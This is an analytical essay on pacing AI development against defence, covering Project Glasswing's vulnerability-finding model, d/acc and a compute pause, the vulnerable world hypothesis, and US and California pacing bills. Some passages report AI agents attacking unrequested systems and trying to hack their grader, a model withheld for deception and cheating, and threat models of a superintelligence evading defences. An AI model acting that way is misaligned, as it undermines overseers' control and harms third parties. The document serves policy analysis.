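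In October, Anthropic combined Glasswing with another scheme, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026). Security professionals can now apply for one of three levels of access, while the models available to everyone block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic tested the levels on 50 tasks with a model called Claude Opus 5.5. Ordinary users couldn't get past the first prompt on any task. The safeguards blocked 46 tasks at the level for defensive work and none at the level for authorised testers. They completed 34 tasks, as many as with no safeguards, so safety at that level depends almost entirely on how well Anthropic vets applicants.

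#### How soon others caught up

The lead over other large AI companies was short. OpenAI's model was already completing one of AISI's two simulations in May, and Anthropic predicted in June that many companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But rivals' models don't necessarily help attackers, because a company can put safeguards on a model it runs itself. If the model is open-weight, anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards.

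Before Glasswing began, AISI had estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to eight months. The estimate covers AI ability in general, so the gap in finding flaws could be longer or shorter. If it is the same, an open-weight model as good as Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and December 2026. In either month, most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects would still have been unpatched.

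The most capable models have also kept improving. On 1 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two models had just completed the hardest simulation AISI has built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and the NCSC advised organisations to install patches within hours. Defenders who had fixed every flaw Mythos Preview could find might still be exposed to flaws that a newer model finds.

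### The rise in attacks

At the start of November, officials could see that software makers were fixing more flaws but hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers who combined software meant for authorised security testing with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

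The attackers were exploiting old kinds of weakness, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections between programs. AI let them search for these faster and more thoroughly, at little cost. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen, and that they were easy to detect for now because they generated so much activity. But one of its technology chiefs expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, since automated defences weren't yet mature enough to rely on.

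Glasswing mostly dealt with flaws in software, while many of these attacks succeeded because of how organisations had set up and maintained their systems. An organisation that leaves a forgotten key exposed, for example, gains little from a repaired flaw in its web browser. The NCSC had told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", according to The Record, and security staff who are busy installing hundreds of patches may have less time to look for forgotten keys.

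AI may eventually do more of the repair work. Many Glasswing partners already use it to write patches, and Anthropic has said it will gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. But The Hacker News cites research by two security companies showing that AI-written patches can introduce new flaws, so people still need to review them. Users also have to install a patch before it protects them.

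### What the head start achieved

Anthropic deserves some credit for the 629 open-source repairs, since each came after it had reported the flaw, but it is unclear how many would have happened anyway. Publicly available models can also find many flaws, and the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the Linux operating system, patched more than a thousand in October. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the flaws added to the main public catalogue this year, about 0.5% of the total. The private repairs by Glasswing partners may be much more important, but outsiders can't count them.

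Attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could also mean that developers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, which was the purpose of the project. The count does not separate flaws that were fixed in time from flaws that no attacker would have wanted.

The rise in attacks doesn't show whether the head start worked either. It began about five months after Glasswing did, but the attackers mostly used weaknesses that the project wasn't designed to remove. Without the head start, there might have been more attacks, or about the same number. A more direct test would be to give a new model two sets of similar programs, one that Glasswing partners had scanned and repaired and one they hadn't, and count the serious flaws it finds in each.

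## When is steering not enough without slowing down?

Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported through Project Glasswing were still unpatched after seven months. A longer head start would have helped, but AI companies would have had to hold back powerful models for longer to provide it. Supporters of differential technology development disagree about how often defenders will need this kind of delay. Some think protective technology can usually be ready in time if enough people work on it. Others think powerful AI is an exception, and that the defences will come too late unless developers slow down.

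### What d/acc asks for

The best-known programme for hastening defences is d/acc, which Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2023 and developed in January 2025. He wants people to keep inventing quickly but to concentrate on tools that protect more than they harm and don't centralise power. He thinks these aims support each other because free, decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, and he gives Switzerland as an example. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all and then rule by the strongest.

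He illustrates the idea with an imagined pandemic in 2042. People carry pocket testers that detect the new virus in the air, and most buildings already filter their air. About 60% of people wear a mask or stay at home when their tester detects the virus, and the outbreak is over in two months. Suppose that with filtering alone, each infected person would infect an average of two others. If 60% of infected people avoid passing the virus on, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak shrinks without a lockdown.

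Buterin defends d/acc partly by describing what goes wrong when people drop one part of it. Spreading technology widely without favouring defence may prevent a dictatorship for a while, but everyone would live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and eventually somebody might offer to protect the rest and then stay in charge permanently. Spreading AI widely also does nothing to stop AI systems from becoming more powerful than humans.

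A strong central authority might build defences faster than a decentralised approach would, but it might also be the source of the danger. His main example is COVID-19. Governments had funded virus experiments that may have caused the pandemic, although its origin is still disputed, and the WHO took years to acknowledge that the disease spreads through the air.

If people stop accelerating technology, they lose the benefits it would bring, and whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin accepts that restraint can work for a time, as it has with nuclear non-proliferation, but says such strategies "cannot work forever".

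### If powerful AI is only a few years away

Buterin found AI safety researchers' criticism of his 2023 essay the most compelling. They said people could build all the defences the essay proposed if they had half a century. But they argued that AI might match human abilities within three years and become superintelligent three years after that, so people also have to "slow down the bad", even if this upsets powerful people.

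Six years isn't long for this kind of work. Clancy estimated that a new technology takes more than 70 years to reach the average person in the world after its discovery. Some forecasts have also shortened since Buterin wrote. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of when an AI will outperform human AI researchers. One member's median date is May 2027, and the other authors' median dates are later that year.

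Buterin's first answer is liability for the harm that AI does. If he became convinced that liability was not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment.

#### How the standby pause would work

Manufacturers would build a secure component into industrial AI hardware. The hardware would stop unless it received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every device, so nobody could keep one data centre running without keeping them all running, and governments would find it hard to exempt their own armed forces. The scheme would not cover personal computers, so some computing power would remain.

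The length of the delay would depend on how quickly researchers learned to get the same results with less computing power. If the amount they needed fell by two-thirds each year, they would make up for a 90% cut in about two years and a 99% cut in about four. In practice they would probably take longer, because they need computing power to test new methods.

The pause would also take years to prepare. If the world's stock of AI chips doubles every year and only new chips have the component, 90% of the stock will have it after a little over three years, and 99% after nearly seven. Governments with five years left would have to start almost immediately. Buterin also mentions making owners register their chips and prove where they are, which might give governments some control over older chips.

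Since the chips need all three signatures, any one of the bodies could stop them. If each body had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, because of a dispute or a technical fault, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 79%. The bodies would have to be far more reliable than that. Each would also have a powerful threat to use against the others. Buterin thinks the ability to pause would itself do developers little harm, but that seems too optimistic unless these problems can be solved.

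The cut would also affect defenders, including those who use AI to find and repair software flaws. A pause without exemptions would stop their work in the largest data centres.

#### What the proposal concedes

Buterin calls liability and the pause "temporary stopgaps" because he expects that anything possible on a supercomputer will be possible on a laptop about five years later. Defenders would use the extra time to build what d/acc recommends. He thinks a year of work at wartime intensity could easily be worth a hundred years of complacency. Operation Warp Speed gives this some support, though even its money couldn't quickly fix every shortage.

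Buterin concedes a good deal to his critics here. If AI is coming soon, hastening defences can't replace delay, because the defences will be ready in time only if something else slows AI down. He still differs from people who want to slow AI now, because he would use the pause only once there were signs of catastrophic danger.

### Could defences ever be enough?

A stronger objection would apply even if people had decades to prepare. It has three premises: defences must hold in every domain where an attack could be catastrophic, some attacks may have no affordable defence, and a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers didn't intend, could get round defences built for human attackers. If these are true, preventing a catastrophe requires keeping attackers from getting the capability to cause one.

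#### Defence has to hold in every domain

Buterin lists three ways an AI might take over the world. It could hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust each other. If the defence against each had an independent 90% chance of holding, there would be only about a 73% chance that all three held.

But an attack usually takes several steps, and defenders can stop it by blocking any one of them. To release an engineered virus, an attacker has to design it, get the materials, make it and spread it without being caught. If defenders have an even chance of blocking each of these four, only about 6% of attempts succeed. An imperfect defence may also turn an attack that would have killed everyone into a disaster that people survive. So defenders do need some protection in every domain, but it doesn't have to be perfect.

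#### Some attacks may have no affordable defence

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because they think some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI development.

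Bostrom's 2019 paper puts this worry in general form by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

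His best-known example is "easy nukes". Suppose physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing a current through metal between two sheets of glass. If one person in ten million would destroy a city given the chance, the world would have about 800 such people, and no known shield could protect every city from them. Other black balls could do harm without a malicious individual. One might be a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever country strikes first, and another a cheap, useful activity that does a little damage each time.

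Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. If it is true, his main remedies are much better policing and global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he imagines a world where everyone wears a "freedom tag" that continuously uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. He doesn't recommend building such a system, but Buterin cites it as an example of the centralised control that d/acc should avoid.

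Biological weapons may not be as hard to defend against as easy nukes. An air filter removes most airborne particles whether or not anyone has identified the virus on them, and DNA screening can stop an attacker from getting materials. Neither does much to protect crops or wild animals. But the lack of a defence against a weapon is a reason to restrict that weapon, and it becomes a reason to slow AI when AI would put the weapon within many people's reach. Barnett and Scher expect this because developers will probably release very capable models that anyone can download.

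#### A superintelligence could get round defences built for people

DNA suppliers check customers' identities, but a superintelligence might persuade a trusted scientist to place its order. It might also design a dangerous sequence that no screening list includes. Barnett and Scher think loss of control is the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon.

A 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face lends this premise some support. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how a group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the program that was grading their work. The attacks hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei, who runs Anthropic, worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar goals could take over the entire internet.

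Some defences don't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. Programmers can prove mathematically that software meets its specification, and even a clever attacker can't make a valid proof false. But the attacker can look for something the specification left out, or deceive the people who run the software.

Defenders would have AI too. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be one of the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly. This helps only if the defenders' AI is trustworthy. If all companies use similar training methods, their systems may all go wrong in similar ways. Safety technology may therefore matter more here than any defensive technology, and safety researchers may need more time to develop it.

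### A halt and its alternatives

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. They expect governments to eventually use it to halt frontier AI development until scientists have good reason to think development can resume safely. That could take decades, whereas Buterin's pause would last a year or two. Barnett and Scher's ratings of four possible futures are based on judgement rather than measurement.

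| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime or values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project to build advanced AI first | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, much as in 2025 | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Even supporters of a halt see a moderate risk that it would lead to a lasting bad regime. They also say that a halt would be hard to implement, and that it would be incomplete as a strategy because people would still have to work out how to build advanced AI safely.

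### The case for slowing AI

In her 2022 essay on slowing AI, Katja Grace asks why people who think AI might kill everyone so rarely try to slow it down. She argues that they are too quick to call the situation an arms race. In an arms race, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. But if whoever builds the technology will probably lose control of it, the winner is harmed too, and a well-informed country would prefer that nobody built it. She also thinks people can slow AI in many ways short of a worldwide ban, such as by persuading researchers to work on something else.

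In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Amodei thinks this made little sense then, because nobody had a good plan for the time. In his view, models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying their risks was like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

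By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and researchers could learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He believes one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to make AI safer. A delay is more valuable when there is useful work to do during it, so the best time to slow down is probably late, when models are informative but not yet too dangerous to study.

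### The case against

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Suppose a careful company is ahead, and its risk of causing a catastrophe is 10% if it proceeds now and 5% if it waits a year. A careless rival's risk would be 30%. If q is the chance that the rival overtakes during that year, the total risk with the delay is 5% × (1 − q) + 30% × q, which is below 10% only if q is below 20%. A company far ahead can therefore reduce the risk by waiting, but one that is only a few weeks ahead may increase it.

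An agreement that also binds the rival would remove this problem. Grace's argument about arms races helps explain why the rival might agree, but only if the rival believes the danger is real. A government that thinks its rivals are exaggerating the risk will see an invitation to pause as a trick.

Delay could also lead to more deaths, since advanced AI might help cure diseases. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. How much weight this argument deserves depends largely on whether one counts only people alive today.

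Whoever decides how fast AI may advance would also have considerable power. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. Karpf points out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown might suit the leader by making it harder for others to catch up.

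Governments have conflicts of interest too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed that the United States gain a decisive lead in AI and then essentially force China to accept limits. Buterin thinks this could bring the dangers of both a race and centralised power, and he would rather limit everyone equally.

### Who has to agree

A single foundation can pay for better air filters, and the filters work even if every AI company ignores them. Slowing AI development usually requires companies to agree on a limit. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of honouring it, the chance that all five do is about 59%. With twenty companies, it falls to about 12%. A few companies that break the limit may not ruin the agreement if they are far behind, but holding back the leaders gives those companies time to catch up.

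Amodei's plan starts with a step any company can take, which is to let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun doing so. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, with government support because some forms of coordination might be illegal. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. That agreement would be the hardest to verify.

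The contrast has exceptions. One company can delay its own model, and a state where several leading developers work can pass laws that bind all of them. Defences also need cooperation once they are invented, because people have to install the filters.

### What companies and lawmakers had done by December 2026

In September, OpenAI held back a model on its own. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the company had expected the model to be much better at handling tasks without human help.

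The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a release for safety, at least when the fault would also annoy customers. But the research behind the product was not held back, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Parekh (2026) reports in the technology newsletter *AI* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. The company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

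Such a wait matters more as AI research gets faster. Suppose each new model speeds up work on the next, so that five models take 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10 days to develop, or 310 days in total. A 14-day wait before each would add 70 days, and a 60-day wait would add 300. The 14-day wait adds less than a tenth to the time needed for the first model but more than doubles it for the last. The actual delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

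#### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is the most detailed federal proposal to limit the pace of AI. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, announced an outline of the act on 19 November. Jacobs and Don Beyer are Democrats, and Celeste Maloy is a Republican. The act would let states adopt stronger rules.

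By 4 December the sponsors had produced a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls it the first bill to deal directly with pacing. It would let CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, require developers to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit what goes into developing frontier models and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use, which the public argument over GPT-6.1 Astra's release largely left out.

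The bill would almost immediately give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to halt dangerous models, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to begin. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, those measures would start in September 2028, more than a year after the earliest of the AI Futures Project's median dates. The emergency power is closer to Buterin's standby pause, but it covers only one country.

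Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligence. In mid-September, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that the Senate had no timetable for voting on the ban. It hadn't become law by early December, when Sanders called for a ban again. A ban is closer to Bill Joy's relinquishment than to steering, though defenders could still use less powerful AI.

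#### A bill that treats defence differently

California's SB 27 combines delay and defence more closely than these proposals. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *RTFB* that it came before the state legislature on 7 December, together with SB 11, which would impose an outright moratorium. From April 2027, SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers may use for frontier AI research. They would also have to wait a set period before using a new model to develop better AI, but could use it immediately for safety and security work. Protective work would therefore get each new model first, which is a direct form of differential technology development.

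Lifland and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, hope it could gain a year or so, which is a quite optimistic estimate. They also see a large loophole. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and better methods may soon let a smaller new model outperform the large older ones that companies would otherwise have to use. Nobody would have to check the companies' reports on how they use computing power until October 2028. The bill doesn't yet say how strict the cap will be or how long the wait will last.

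### Which mix fits which danger

Speeding up a protective technology can be enough when people know how to build it and have time to install it. Encryption that resists quantum computers is the clearest case, as long as organisations switch to it in time.

The number of developers matters more when time is short. If only a handful of companies are close to a dangerous capability, and a year or two would let defenders or safety researchers finish useful work, a coordinated slowdown is reasonable. Advanced AI appears to be in this position now. The slowdown should exempt protective work where possible, as SB 27 does, so that it doesn't delay defences too.

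When many groups can build a technology, a limit on the leading developers soon stops working. Governments and funders would do better to assume that attackers will have the technology and spend the remaining time on defences. They can also control things that attackers still need, such as synthetic DNA.

If there is no prospect of an adequate defence, as with mirror bacteria, the reasonable course is to prevent the technology while few people can build it. The hardest case would be a technology that many people could soon build and that has no defence. A modest delay or more spending on defences would help little, which leaves the intrusive policing that Bostrom describes and Buterin fears. Governments have the best chance of avoiding the need for such policing if they slow the technology early, because each new developer makes an agreement harder to reach and enforce.
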